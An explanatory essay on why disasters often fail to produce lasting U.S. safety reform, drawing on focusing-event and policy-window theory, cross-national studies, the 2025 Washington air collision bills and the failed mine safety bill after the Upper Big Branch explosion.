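# Catastrophes that failed to produce lasting safety reform

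## How a disaster becomes a law, and where the process can stop

Much of U.S. safety law dates from particular disasters. Pilots like to say that aviation regulations are "written in blood", a saying that AVweb's *In Case You Thought Airline Flying Was Always Safe, Consider 1958* treats as common knowledge. Critics of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil aviation regulator, call it a "tombstone agency". Origins' *Aviation Disasters that Improved Safety* explains the term to mean that change comes only after someone has died, and usually after many people have. Disasters have changed the law in other fields too. In 1972 the public learned that researchers at Tuskegee, Alabama, had for decades left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated in order to study the disease. Two years later Congress passed the National Research Act, which led to ethics boards for federally funded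 research on human subjects. AI Impacts, which studies the future of artificial intelligence, includes this case in *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of events that changed the rules for a technology or an industry.

One reason for the pattern is that US regulators have to weigh a new rule's benefits against its costs. In aviation, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, they do this largely by citing past deaths and arguing that the rule would prevent more. When the foundation wrote, each life a regulator expected to save offset about $6.4 million in costs to the industry. A regulator with no recent deaths to cite can therefore show little benefit. After more than a decade without an accident at a major US airline, the FAA could barely justify a long-awaited rule on fatigue.

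But many deadly events produce no new rule. School shootings get Congress's attention but do not often change policy (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, *During Disaster*, 2021). The death toll alone does not determine whether Congress passes a law. Congress passed a mine safety law within six months of the 2006 Sago mine disaster, which killed 12, but it never passed the mine safety bill that followed the 2010 explosion at West Virginia's Upper Big Branch coal mine, which killed 29 men.

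### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists call such a disaster a focusing event, meaning a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that draws public and official attention to a problem. John Kingdon coined the term in a 1984 book on how issues reach the US government. He used it loosely, applying it to crises, symbols that catch on, and policymakers' personal experiences. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and narrowed the term to events that are sudden, fairly rare, harmful (or a sign of harm to come), concentrated on a particular place or community, and known to officials and the public at almost the same time.

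Birkland called these *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will draw or how people will interpret it. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 did no visible damage and by all accounts killed no one, which left it open to interpretation. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) recounts that the nuclear industry went before Congress willingly and presented the accident as a success, on the grounds that the backup systems had held. Oil companies could hardly present the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill as a success when there were pictures of oiled birds, and the spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress.

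A new law needs more than attention. Kingdon described three "streams" that run more or less independently: problems that people notice, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, which covers elections, interest groups and the public mood. A policy window is the limited period in which attention, an available proposal and political conditions together make a new law possible. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out in *Multiple streams analysis* that most windows close before anyone uses them. This is because attention can jump to a new problem overnight, while a workable proposal takes a long time to draft, circulate and revise until enough people can accept it. Successful advocates tend to have a draft ready before the disaster, because those who start drafting that day are usually too late.

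Anthony Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) gives the classic account of why attention fades, an "issue-attention cycle" in five stages. First, a bad condition exists but only experts worry about it. Second, a dramatic event alarms the public, which is also confident that the country can fix the problem soon. Third, people realize what a fix would cost, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit some people, often millions. Fourth, interest declines as some people lose heart, others feel threatened and others get bored. Fifth, the issue gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest. Downs thought the cycle most likely when a minority suffers, a majority or a powerful minority benefits from the arrangements that cause the suffering, and the problem is no longer exciting to watch.

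Downs argued that agencies and programs founded at the height of concern tend to outlive it, and usually leave the problem with more attention than it had before. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) checked part of this against the record of government reorganization and found that activity peaked during the period of greatest public concern or immediately afterwards. This finding shows when reorganization happened, but not whether the new offices did any good.

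If Downs is right about the third stage, delay helps opponents of reform. Birkland says that people who want change try to attach their proposal to the disaster while alarm is high, and people who oppose it try to slow things down until the talk turns to costs. Opponents can often block a proposal by postponing the argument, without having to win it.

### Six stages from disaster to lasting law

The path from a disaster to a lasting safety law can be divided into six stages: attention, diagnosis, proposal, passage, implementation and survival. A recent air crash illustrates them. On January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard both.

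The crash drew attention at once because it was the deadliest on US soil since 2001. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal body that can recommend rules but cannot impose them, diagnosed the causes. Ryan (2026) reports in *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* that the board found problems in the design of the airspace, oversight by the FAA and the Army, air traffic control procedures and collision-avoidance technology. Aircraft near busy airports already had to carry equipment that broadcasts their position, known as ADS-B Out, but not ADS-B In, the receiver that shows pilots the traffic around them. In the board's simulations, a receiver could have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact.

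After disasters, officials produce "lessons learned" reports, often in great haste. Birkland has studied these reports and calls them "fantasy documents" because, according to Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, they serve political needs more than administrative ones.

The proposal stage turns a diagnosis into a text that a legislature can vote on or an agency can issue. The NTSB made 50 recommendations, and members of Congress wrote two rival bills. The Senate's ROTOR Act centered on the receivers. The board objected to the first version of the House's ALERT Act because it did not fully adopt several recommendations, including the receiver mandate. Passage is the formal adoption of one such text. Scholars were slow to treat passage as a separate problem. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews the later work, including a model that separates the window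 in which an issue gets onto the agenda from the window in which a decision becomes possible. Party numbers and the power to block matter most in the second window.

After a law passes, someone has to carry it out. For the collision bills, this would mean fitting receivers to thousands of aircraft; the ROTOR Act gave operators until the end of 2031. The last stage is survival, and failure there is called rollback, the later weakening or repeal of a safety measure adopted after a disaster.

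Real cases do not always follow this order. In *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, Birkland (2005) lists the standard complaints about stage models: steps go missing or happen out of sequence, and the process may never finish. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the USA Patriot Act, which widened police and intelligence powers, more than a year before the official commission of inquiry existed. The act passed before the diagnosis was ready because the proposal already was, and conservatives had wanted many of its provisions for years.

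A little arithmetic shows why a chain of likely steps so often fails. Suppose that each of the six stages has an 80% chance of success. The chance that all six succeed is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26,

or about 26%. To bring the whole chain up to an even chance, each step would need to succeed about 89% of the time.

These probabilities are only illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and multiplying them assumes that the steps are independent, so that success at one doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) raised much the same objection to a well-known calculation by Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, which made the success of any federal program look like a paradox. Alexander argued that the result depended on the assumptions and that the probabilities had no empirical basis. Relaxing the assumptions changes the result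 considerably. If one cause, such as a president determined to have the law, decides the outcome of all six steps together, the overall chance of success rises towards 80%. If advocates get a second, equally good try at every step, each step succeeds 96% of the time and all six succeed about 78% of the time. The calculation still illustrates that a reform can fail even if no single step looked hopeless, and that persistence can greatly improve its chances.

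### Where a bill can stop in Congress

The US Congress has two chambers, the House of Representatives with 435 members and the Senate with 100. To become law, a bill must pass both chambers with the same text. The president must then sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto. A person, committee or minority of votes can stop a bill at many stages, called veto points.

The leaders of each chamber first send a new bill to the committee responsible for its subject. The committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, largely decides whether the bill gets a hearing and a vote, and most bills go no further. A chair who dislikes a bill can leave it off the schedule rather than defeat it in public. House members can force a bill out of committee if 218 of them sign a petition, but they rarely manage it.

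In the House, a bill that leaves committee normally needs a simple majority, and the majority party's leaders control when and on what terms it comes to a vote. Leaders can also use a fast track called "suspension of the rules", usually for bills they expect to pass easily. Under this procedure, debate is short and nobody may offer amendments, but the bill needs two-thirds of those voting (AVweb, *House Fails To Advance ROTOR Act*, 2026).

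They were wrong about the ROTOR Act, which the Senate had passed without dissent in December 2025. Reuters' *US House fails to pass aviation safety bill after Pentagon drops support* (2026) reports that the House voted 264 to 133 in favor on February 24, 2026, after the Pentagon raised last-minute objections. The bill needed two-thirds of the 397 votes, or 265, so it failed by one. Under the ordinary procedure, which requires only a majority, 264 votes would have passed it easily.

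The Senate has different obstacles. It does much of its routine work by unanimous consent, which means a bill passes if no senator objects. A single objection forces the bill into a slower process, in which opponents can prolong debate until 60 senators vote to end it. The final vote needs only a simple majority, but a bill with 55 supporters may never reach it. Since one party seldom holds 60 seats, most contested safety bills need votes from both parties. The main exception is a special budget procedure, which is of little use for safety rules because it is largely limited to taxes and spending.

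Time is also an obstacle, because a Congress lasts two years and every unfinished bill lapses when it ends, so sponsors must start again. The House passed its own ALERT Act in April 2026, and the two chambers then spent months reconciling the texts. On December 7, 2026, near the end of the session, committee leaders announced a compromise that would require the receivers on both military and civilian aircraft in crowded airspace, except on special high-security missions. Associated Press' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms to prevent another DC* (2026) reported that the leaders expected to place it in a large year-end package, probably a bill to keep the government funded. Attaching a reform to a bill that has to pass is a common way to get around the veto points. The measure was still not law more than 22 months after the crash, even though the cause had been diagnosed exactly,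 the families were organized and persistent, and hardly anyone openly opposed the goal.

### Who can undo a safety measure

Safety measures also come from sources other than Congress, which often act faster. The measures differ most in how easily someone can reverse them.

A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and only a later law or a court ruling can undo it. The obstacles that make a statute hard to pass also make it hard to repeal, because opponents must get a repeal through the same committees and win the same 60 votes in the Senate. They may still deny it funding or persuade an agency to enforce it weakly.

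An agency rule is a binding regulation that a government agency issues under an existing statute. A later administration can rewrite the rule, but this can take years because the administration must normally publish a draft, take public comments and give reasons that will stand up in court. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency exceeded its powers. Congress can also cancel a recent rule by simple majorities in both chambers, with the president's signature.

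Executive policy, meaning an order or funding condition that a president or agency sets without a new statute, is faster still. It can take effect within days, but a successor can generally revoke it with a signature. A voluntary commitment is even weaker, because the company or industry group that made it can usually drop it at will. Pressure from customers or insurers, or fear of embarrassment, may lead a company to keep its promise, but a regulator generally cannot enforce it unless an existing law or contract makes it binding.

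The ranking is based only on durability, so it does not mean a statute is always the best response to a disaster. A well-drafted agency rule may do more than a vague law, and an executive order may be the only measure achievable in the first month.

### Judging the outcome

Readers can compare very different cases by asking whether a government adopted anything binding, whether the measure addressed the cause that investigators found, and whether it was still in force years later.

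Even sincere hearings, reports and pledges do not satisfy the first question. The second question is necessary because a new law is weak evidence of learning. DeLeo and colleagues note that many laws passed after disasters only send more money to existing programs, with no assessment of whether those programs work. The September 11 hijackers carried weapons through airport checkpoints and got through cockpit doors that did not lock. The Patriot Act addressed neither weakness, and separate legislation later dealt with screening and cockpit security. The third question takes longer to answer. Birkland looked for an event's effect on the political agenda within two years, but a rule can last well beyond that and still be undone by the next administration.

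A "no" to the first question does not always mean failure. Sometimes the existing law was adequate and somebody broke it. It then makes sense to prosecute or hire more inspectors, and a new statute would add little. The test is whether investigators found a gap in the rules or a breach of them. After the Washington collision, the NTSB found that no rule required the receivers that could have warned the crews, and it asked for such a rule.

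## How often disasters change policy

Hurricanes have done far more damage to the United States than oil spills have, but most have led to little beyond relief money, while the *Exxon Valdez* spill led to a major prevention law. In *After Disaster*, Birkland tried to explain this difference by studying earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents over about three decades from 1960. He measured how much attention events drew in newspaper stories and congressional testimony. He also looked at who testified, and whether they talked about preventing future disasters or paying for the damage already done.

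Earthquakes and hurricanes are useful to compare because both visibly wreck buildings and kill people. After earthquakes, seismologists and engineers asked Congress for research and better building codes, and in 1977 Congress created a national earthquake program. No comparable group of experts pressed Congress after hurricanes, and the hearings dealt mostly with relief. Birkland records in *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) that Congress did not set up a similar program for windstorms until 2004, when it copied the earthquake program's design.

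Environmental groups campaigned about oil spills, bills to address them had been waiting for years, and people could see the oiled birds. Nuclear power had organized campaigners too, but the industry was also organized, and the harm at Three Mile Island was invisible. That accident led to new agency rules and an industry safety body, but no sweeping statute. Organized advocates, a ready remedy and visible harm therefore all seem to matter, though four fields are too few to tell which matters most.

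Even when Congress acts, it tends to pay for repairs rather than prevention. According to Birkland, this is because officials have more pressing business before a disaster, and afterwards residents want their homes and roads back. Residents then lose interest in the next storm just when rebuilding offers the best chance to prepare for it. A 1988 law set aside federal money for reducing future damage, but up to mid-1996 this came to less than 2% of spending on general disaster relief, and states could get it only after a disaster had struck. Yet Birkland cites an estimate that such work brings four dollars in benefits for every dollar spent.

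### Why lists of successful reforms mislead

*Lessons of Disaster* lists fifteen federal laws on natural hazards from 1950 to 2004. The list leaves out every disaster that produced no law, so readers could easily conclude from it that disasters reliably produce laws. AI Impacts' catalogue of warning signs has the same problem, because its compilers looked for events that had changed the rules.

This is selection bias, and it can be large. As a hypothetical example, suppose a country has 100 disasters and people remember every one that led to a law.

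| Disasters followed by a law | True success rate | Apparent rate if people forget all the others | Apparent rate if people remember one in ten of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 10% | 10 of 10 = 100% | 10 of 19 = 53% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 30 of 30 = 100% | 30 of 37 = 81% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 60 of 60 = 100% | 60 of 64 = 94% |

If people forget every disaster that didn't lead to reform, the apparent success rate is 100%, whatever the true rate. If they remember a few, a true rate of 10% can still look like 53%. A collection of disasters chosen because reform failed has the opposite bias and will show a success rate of zero, so case studies of failure can explain how reform fails but not how often.

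A count of laws also treats every law as an improvement. The first federal flood insurance law, passed in 1956, never took effect because the House refused to fund it. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) into a new department focused on terrorism. Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009), argues that the September 11 attacks had revealed no weakness in emergency management that called for the change, and that the new emphasis left the country less able to deal with natural disasters. In 2006, after Hurricane Katrina, Congress gave FEMA back the preparedness work that the 2002 act had taken away, so a count would include two reforms even though the second partly undid the first.

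### Natural disasters in 85 countries

One way to avoid selection bias is to measure how badly disasters hit each country in a large group, and only then look at what happened to policy. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) did this for 85 countries. Its policy data came from the Hyogo Framework for Action, a United Nations program under which governments scored their own progress, from 1 to 5, on 22 activities to reduce disaster risk. The researchers measured policy change as each country's average score for 2011–2015 minus its average for 2007–2011.

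The study took its disaster data from EM-DAT, an international database. It counted events, deaths, people affected and economic losses in each country in 2007–2011, and divided each figure by that country's long-term average. A result above 1 meant the period had been unusually bad for that country. This adjustment matters because a flood that is routine in one place may be a shock in another.

Countries with unusually bad periods did not improve the most, although they should have if disasters drive reform. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. It stayed that way after adjustments for income, starting scores and type of hazard, and when the long-term average covered 20, 30 or 40 years instead of 10.

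About three-quarters of the countries nevertheless reported progress. So someone who studied only one badly hit country would probably have found that its policies improved afterwards, and might have credited the disaster with a change that was happening in most countries anyway.

Although the average was weak, some countries' results differed greatly. Chile and Japan are both rich, and both suffered losses several times their 30-year averages. Japan's losses included those from the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, which caused the Fukushima nuclear accident. Chile's score rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest gain in the study, while Japan's did not change. Nohrstedt and colleagues suggest comparing such pairs in depth to find out why their results differ.

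Public blame is one possible explanation for why some disasters change policy and others don't, but case studies conflict. After the 2011 floods in Brisbane, Australia, the media presented the disaster as a failure by officials, and few long-term measures followed. Criticism was also widespread after the 2007 floods in the United Kingdom, but the government carried out several major reforms.

The 85-country study has several weaknesses. Governments scored themselves, although they had little to gain by misreporting, since no money depended on the scores. Chile filed only two of the four possible reports, so its large gain is based on a single comparison. The study also left out nine countries with no recorded disasters, so it shows only that worse disasters did not bring more reform, not that disasters have no effect.

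### Cities and the cost of a disaster

Cities might respond to disasters more readily than national governments because residents can pressure a mayor directly. Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide*, matched 673 disasters with 3,604 measures, such as flood defenses and evacuation plans, that cities reported in 2018 and 2019. For each city, they looked at disasters in the surrounding region over the previous five years.

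Of the measures, 47% dealt with a kind of disaster that the region had recently suffered. This may not reflect learning, because a city on a flood plain has reason to build flood defenses whether or not it flooded last year. In a simple comparison, cities in regions with more disasters took more measures against recently suffered kinds of disaster, but the link disappeared once the researchers allowed for city size, political stability, the time since the last disaster and some other features of the country.

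The number of deaths made almost no difference to how many measures cities took against the same kind of disaster. In countries with stable politics and officials appointed on merit, cities took more measures when economic losses were greater, but in less stable countries they did not. The researchers suggest that a costly disaster may prompt powerful businesses to act, while victims' groups have fewer resources. They did not test this, and wealth could explain much of the pattern. Of the 229 cities in the most stable countries, 227 were in rich countries, which have more property to lose and more capacity to act.

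Cities took more measures after recent disasters, and older disasters had no effect, which fits the idea of a policy window. But cities in regions with frequent disasters took fewer measures against *other* kinds of hazard, so experience may narrow what a city prepares for. The data do not include the date when a city first adopted each measure, so some measures may be older than the disasters that seem to explain them.

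### Climate laws after extreme weather

Other researchers have asked whether extreme weather leads governments to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Governments have less reason to do this than to build flood defenses, because one country's cuts do little to protect it from the next storm. *Extreme weather events do not lead to policy change* (2022) describes a study by Rowan, who examined a sample of temperature shocks and natural disasters from 1990 to 2018 and found that they did not lead to meaningful reforms within three years.

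Some governments may respond even if most do not. The MIT Press Reader's *Do Extreme Weather Events Change Climate Policy?* reports that the political scientist Lauri Peterson also found little sign of a general effect, but did find an effect in well-functioning democracies. *Political Cleavages and Changing Exposure to Global Warming* (2025), which covers 155 countries from 1990 to 2020, found that only governments in the places facing the greatest future climate damage passed emissions laws after disasters. Both results are consistent with a weak average effect, but they differ on which countries are the exceptions.

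The worst disasters may even slow reform. Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Defocusing disasters?*, built a model in which a disaster makes voters more worried about the climate, which raises the political reward for acting. The disaster also destroys output and forces the government to pay for rebuilding, which makes any other policy harder to afford. In the model, a severe enough disaster can raise public demand for climate laws and still reduce the number that pass.

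Galanis and colleagues use the example of a series of windstorms that struck Western Europe in 1990. Between 1989 and 1991, public concern about global warming rose in every country they examined, and it rose most where the damage was largest relative to the economy. But over the following two decades, the countries with the largest relative losses increased their output of climate laws the least. Luxembourg lost the most, about 3% of its GDP, and was the only country with no increase at all. The researchers present this as an illustration rather than a definitive test. The sample is small, and its most extreme case is a very small country.

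Public concern after a disaster may not last long enough to help bring about reform. *Study shows disaster can sway votes but won't deliver climate action* (Darnell, 2026) reports on Australian research that compared weather with climate beliefs, votes and solar panel installations by postcode from 2013 to 2022. Most people did not change their beliefs or behavior, except in a short period after a disaster.

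### COVID-19 as a focusing event

COVID-19 drew more attention than any of these disasters, and many commentators expected it to transform policy. DeLeo and colleagues found that it fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event poorly. The pandemic was rare and harmful, as the definition requires, but it built up over weeks and affected the whole world instead of one place or community. Officials also knew about it before most of the public did.

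COVID-19 still dominated the political agenda. The researchers counted mentions of COVID-19, SARS, Ebola and two kinds of influenza in the *Congressional Record* and *The New York Times* from 1995 to 2020, and COVID-19 had by far the strongest effect on both.

Congress passed eleven COVID-19 laws between March and August 2020, ranging from $8.3 billion for the initial public health response to a $2 trillion relief package. The laws paid for tests and care, supported people and businesses, and loosened the rules of existing programs, but none aimed to prevent another pandemic. Congress could respond quickly to practical problems. After small businesses complained about the terms of a new loan program, it changed them within about three months.

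DeLeo and colleagues point out that a long crisis can create several opportunities for policy change, but that people still living through it need relief first. They thought it likely that Congress would reform public health once the COVID-19 pandemic receded, perhaps on the scale of the changes after September 11. In December 2022, Congress passed a preparedness law as part of a year-end spending package. The law created a White House office for pandemic policy and required the Senate to confirm the head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. These changes were binding but much smaller than the reform they had in mind. Policy on risky pathogen research developed separately.

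### What the counts can miss

The cross-national studies cover floods, storms, earthquakes and similar hazards, and their results may not carry over to industrial accidents. Regulators can ban equipment that causes industrial accidents, such as a faulty valve, but they can't ban a natural hazard. An industrial accident also usually has an owner whom the public can blame, and the government may not have to pay for the damage, so the pressure on budgets that Galanis and colleagues describe should be weaker. Galanis and colleagues also cite Birkland's view that natural disasters lead to policy learning less reliably than man-made ones. Other researchers have counted gun bills in US state legislatures after mass shootings, a subject closer to the politics of safety regulation.

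Broad indices can also miss real reforms. In the 85-country study, a one-point gain on a single activity would raise a country's overall score by only about 0.05. Japan scored zero even though it replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012, a reform that an index of general disaster planning was unlikely to capture.

The measured rate of reform also depends on how long after a disaster researchers look for a response. The 1977 earthquake law responded partly to earthquakes in Alaska in 1964 and in San Fernando, California, in 1971. A study that allowed three years for a response would have counted both as failures. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that opportunities for reform tend to open after experience has built up over several events, which would also take time. The two studies by Nohrstedt and colleagues give this idea little support, since neither found that more frequent disasters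 brought more reform, but each covered only a few years. A longer period would include more late reforms but make it harder to say that the disaster caused them. In the thirteen years between the Alaska earthquake and the law, for example, elections, new research and later disasters could all have contributed.

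## Votes and timing in the failure of the mine safety bill after Upper Big Branch

Before 2010, Congress often passed new safety laws after coal mine disasters. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers, traces this pattern to 1907, when an explosion killed 362 miners at Monongah, West Virginia. After that disaster and a fire that killed 259 in Illinois two years later, Congress created the Bureau of Mines to research safer methods. It passed stronger laws after explosions in 1951, 1968 and 1976, and acted again in 2006 after the Sago disaster. The firm's list leaves out failures such as the 2007 collapse at Utah's Crandall Canyon mine, which led to no new mine safety law. Even so, people had good reason to expect a new law after an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 men on April 5, 2010, in the worst US coal mining disaster in 40 years.

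### How repeat violators avoided closure

The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) can fine mine operators and order miners out of dangerous areas. A 1977 law also required it to issue closure orders to mines with a "pattern of violations". But MSHA had never officially put a mine in that category, as Senator Jay Rockefeller, a West Virginia Democrat, complained in the Congressional Record for September 28, 2010.

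Senator Tom Harkin, an Iowa Democrat, explained why in a speech the same day, printed in the Congressional Record as *Robert C. Byrd Mine and Workplace Safety Act* (2010). MSHA counted only violations that had become final, so an operator could keep a citation out of the count by appealing it, and appeals could take up to three years. In 2007 Massey contested 97% of the citations for serious violations at Upper Big Branch. A mine could also escape the sanction by cutting its violations by more than a third after a written warning. For example, a mine with 300 serious violations could avoid closure by getting down to 199.

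In 2009 inspectors cited Upper Big Branch for 515 violations and issued 54 orders to withdraw miners. They ordered miners out for repeated serious violations at nearly 19 times the national rate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Families of dead miners feel let down by Washington*. Mining companies often appealed, and at the time of the explosion the commission that hears these appeals had a backlog of 16,000 cases.

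### What the Byrd bill would have changed

Congress held hearings within weeks. Stanley Stewart, who worked at Upper Big Branch, told a House committee in Beckley, West Virginia, that miners who raised fears with managers became marked men and eventually lost their jobs. Congress also soon provided an extra $22 million for mine safety enforcement and emergency equipment, but changing the law took longer.

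Democrats wrote House and Senate bills and named them after Robert Byrd, a West Virginia senator who had died that June. The Congressional Record's *Robert C. Byrd Mine Safety Protection Act of 2010* (2010) contains the text that reached the House floor. Its main provisions answered specific gaps:

| Gap in the law or its enforcement | What the bill would have done |
|---|---|
| Appeals kept citations out of the pattern-of-violations count | Judge mines on recent citations, closure orders, accidents and injuries |
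| MSHA could issue subpoenas only for public hearings | Allow subpoenas in all inspections and investigations |
| Miners feared dismissal if they reported hazards | Strengthen protection for whistleblowers and make retaliation a felony |
| Tampering with a methane detector, or warning a mine of an inspection, was a misdemeanor | Make both felonies |
| Inspectors in many areas did not visit at night or on weekends | Require inspections on all shifts and all days of the week |
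| MSHA investigated accidents that its own mistakes might have contributed to | Add an independent panel for any accident that killed three or more people |

The central provision dealt with repeat violators. If a mine showed a pattern of violations over the previous 180 days, MSHA would order its miners out until the operator fixed the hazards. MSHA would then conduct eight regular inspections a year. To leave the program, the mine would need a full year of much better results, including accident and injury rates in the lowest 25 percent for similar mines.

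### From the committee to the House floor

The House Education and Labor Committee approved the first version of the bill by 30 votes to 17 in July 2010, according to the committee's *House Committee Approves Landmark Miner and Worker Safety Legislation*. The bill also strengthened the law that covers most workplaces outside mining. Senators Mike Enzi and Johnny Isakson, Republicans who had helped write the 2006 mine safety law, objected to this expansion in the Senate HELP Committee's *Enzi and Isakson Seek Bipartisan Approach to Mine Safety*. They wanted a bill aimed at deaths in underground coal mines.

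Senate staff from both parties negotiated through the August recess. By Enzi's count, they agreed on about 14 provisions, came close on about six others, and left about seven for the senators to resolve. The talks stopped in September, and each side blamed the other. Enzi said Democrats preferred an election issue to an agreement, while Rockefeller said nobody had called off the talks.

In Equipment World's *W. Va. senators move to 2010 Mine Act by unanimous consent*, a quarry industry association says Rockefeller announced that the talks had failed because Republican staff would not accept any Democratic proposal, and that this led to a postponement until after the November elections. Enzi's staff also told the association that the agreed points did not touch the issues that worried it. A compromise limited to those points might therefore have passed easily and changed little.

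On September 28 Rockefeller asked the Senate to pass the original Democratic bill by unanimous consent. Enzi objected, and his one objection stopped it.

Republicans then won the House in the November elections, so Democrats would keep their majority only until early January. On December 3 George Miller, the California Democrat who chaired the House labor committee, introduced a narrower bill without the general workplace provisions. The House voted on it five days later under suspension of the rules, the same fast-track procedure under which the ROTOR Act failed in 2026.

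The vote was 214 in favor and 193 against. A simple majority of the 407 votes would have been 204, so the bill had ten more than it would have needed under the ordinary procedure. But suspension requires two-thirds:

2/3 × 407 = 271.3, which rounds up to 272.

The bill fell 58 votes short of passing. ProPublica's *House Vote 616* lists 213 Democrats and one Republican voting yes, and 166 Republicans and 27 Democrats voting no. Even if all 27 Democrats had switched sides, the bill would still have been 31 votes short.

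Under the ordinary procedure, the bill might have passed the House, but it probably would still have failed in the Senate. Democrats and their allies held 58 Senate seats that December, two short of the 60 they needed to end debate, and little time remained. A news report on the Society of Environmental Journalists' website called the House defeat mostly symbolic for this reason.

Industry lobbying may have cost the bill some Democratic votes. The National Mining Association spent $3.2 million on lobbying in 2010, part of it against Miller's bill. The US Chamber of Commerce made the bill a "key vote", which signaled that it might consider how members voted when deciding which candidates to support. MapLight's *Democrats Voting Against Mine Safety Bill Took More Money From Mine Owners* (2010) calculated that the 27 Democratic opponents had received an average of $3,374 from mining and manufacturing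 interests and $1,537 from interests tied to mining unions. These are small sums for a congressional campaign, and donors often give to politicians who already agree with them, so the comparison is weak evidence that money changed votes.

The bill also lost votes because of its scope. Miller had dropped sand and gravel mines from the bill but kept underground gold and copper mines because two workers had died at a Nevada gold mine in August. Two Nevada Democrats, Dina Titus and Shelley Berkley, had backed his effort partly because it originally protected construction workers. They voted against the final version, and Titus later said a bill covering only coal would have had a better chance.

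### Waiting for the investigations

Opponents said Congress was legislating before it understood the disaster. Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, told the House that nobody yet knew which laws Massey had broken, which ones MSHA had failed to enforce, and which were inadequate. Her objection was sensible, since investigators were still dealing with water in the mine eight months after the explosion. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, added that Democrats had introduced the bill the previous Friday without warning and were allowing no amendments.

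But the investigations ran much longer than the Democratic majority in the House.

| Date | Months after the explosion | Event |
|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | 3 | House committee approves the first bill |
| September 28, 2010 | 6 | Enzi objects in the Senate |
| December 8, 2010 | 8 | House vote falls 58 short |
| January 2011 | 9 | Republicans take control of the House |
| May 2011 | 13 | Governor's panel reports |
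| December 6, 2011 | 20 | MSHA publishes its final report on the explosion |
| March 2012 | 23 | Two reviews of MSHA's own conduct appear |

MSHA published its final report two days short of a year after the vote. Anyone who wanted to wait for it was in effect asking to leave the decision to the next Congress, whatever their motives. Subpoena power was especially awkward to postpone until the investigations ended, because the investigators could have used it. Rockefeller told the Senate that people were already challenging West Virginia's own subpoenas in court.

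Once the reports were finished, supporters could answer the argument for waiting, but they no longer controlled the House. They had reintroduced the bill in April 2011 and did so again in March 2013. In April 2014 they offered it as an amendment during a committee meeting on other labor bills. By then six reports had called for reforms, according to the House Education and the Workforce Committee Democrats' *Mine Safety Legislation Declared Dead by Chairman Kline, Miller Outraged* (2014). John Kline, the Republican chairman, rejected the amendment, saying more legislation would not by itself protect miners, and promised "responsible and aggressive oversight" instead. The Democrats replied that the committee had held no oversight hearing on mine safety in two years.

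In 2015 Democrats introduced another version, which covered more mines than the earlier ones. A year later, the committee's Democratic members complained in *10 Years After The MINER Act, There's Still More Work To Do* that the committee still had not considered it. The opposition did not depend on the missing reports. Kline objected that MSHA did not need a new law, and the reports gave that position some support.

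### Whether the existing law was strong enough

Methane often starts a coal mine explosion. The first blast throws coal dust into the air, where it ignites and can carry the explosion through miles of tunnels. Operators can prevent this by removing coal dust and spreading crushed rock, which does not burn.

MSHA's investigators concluded that a methane ignition at Upper Big Branch set off a massive coal dust explosion after Massey had allowed dust to build up and had failed to maintain ventilation and water sprays. MSHA called the disaster "entirely preventable" and identified Massey's unlawful policies and practices as the root cause. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *US Labor Departments MSHA cites corporate culture as root cause*, MSHA issued 369 citations and orders and proposed $10.8 million in penalties, the largest total in its history.

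Massey disagreed, and in its June 2011 report it blamed a sudden, unpreventable inundation of natural gas and called MSHA's investigation flawed, according to Insurance Journal (2011). If Massey was right, neither better enforcement nor a new law could have prevented the explosion. But the size of the blast is hard to explain by gas alone. An expert panel from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, judged that if MSHA had enforced the rules properly, even a gas explosion would have lacked enough fuel to set off a massive dust explosion, Mining Monthly reports. So even if Massey was right about the gas, that would not excuse the coal dust.

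The same panel strengthened the opponents' case about existing powers. It concluded that timely enforcement of existing law would have made the explosion less likely and might have prevented it, according to NPR's *Report Mine Safety Agency Could Have Prevented Deadly Disaster* (2012). The panel appointed by West Virginia's governor also said that MSHA had failed in its duty, according to KUNC's *Report Blasts Massey for Deviance in Safety Culture* (2011).

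MSHA's review of its own conduct was less critical. It found that inspectors had missed parts of the mine, accumulations of coal dust and flaws in the ventilation plan. Safety+Health's *MSHA review describes enforcement mistakes at UBB* says the review linked these failures to budget cuts and inexperienced inspectors. But the reviewers found no evidence that MSHA's staff or its safety standards had caused the explosion. The NIOSH panel criticized the reviewers for not asking whether better enforcement would have prevented it.

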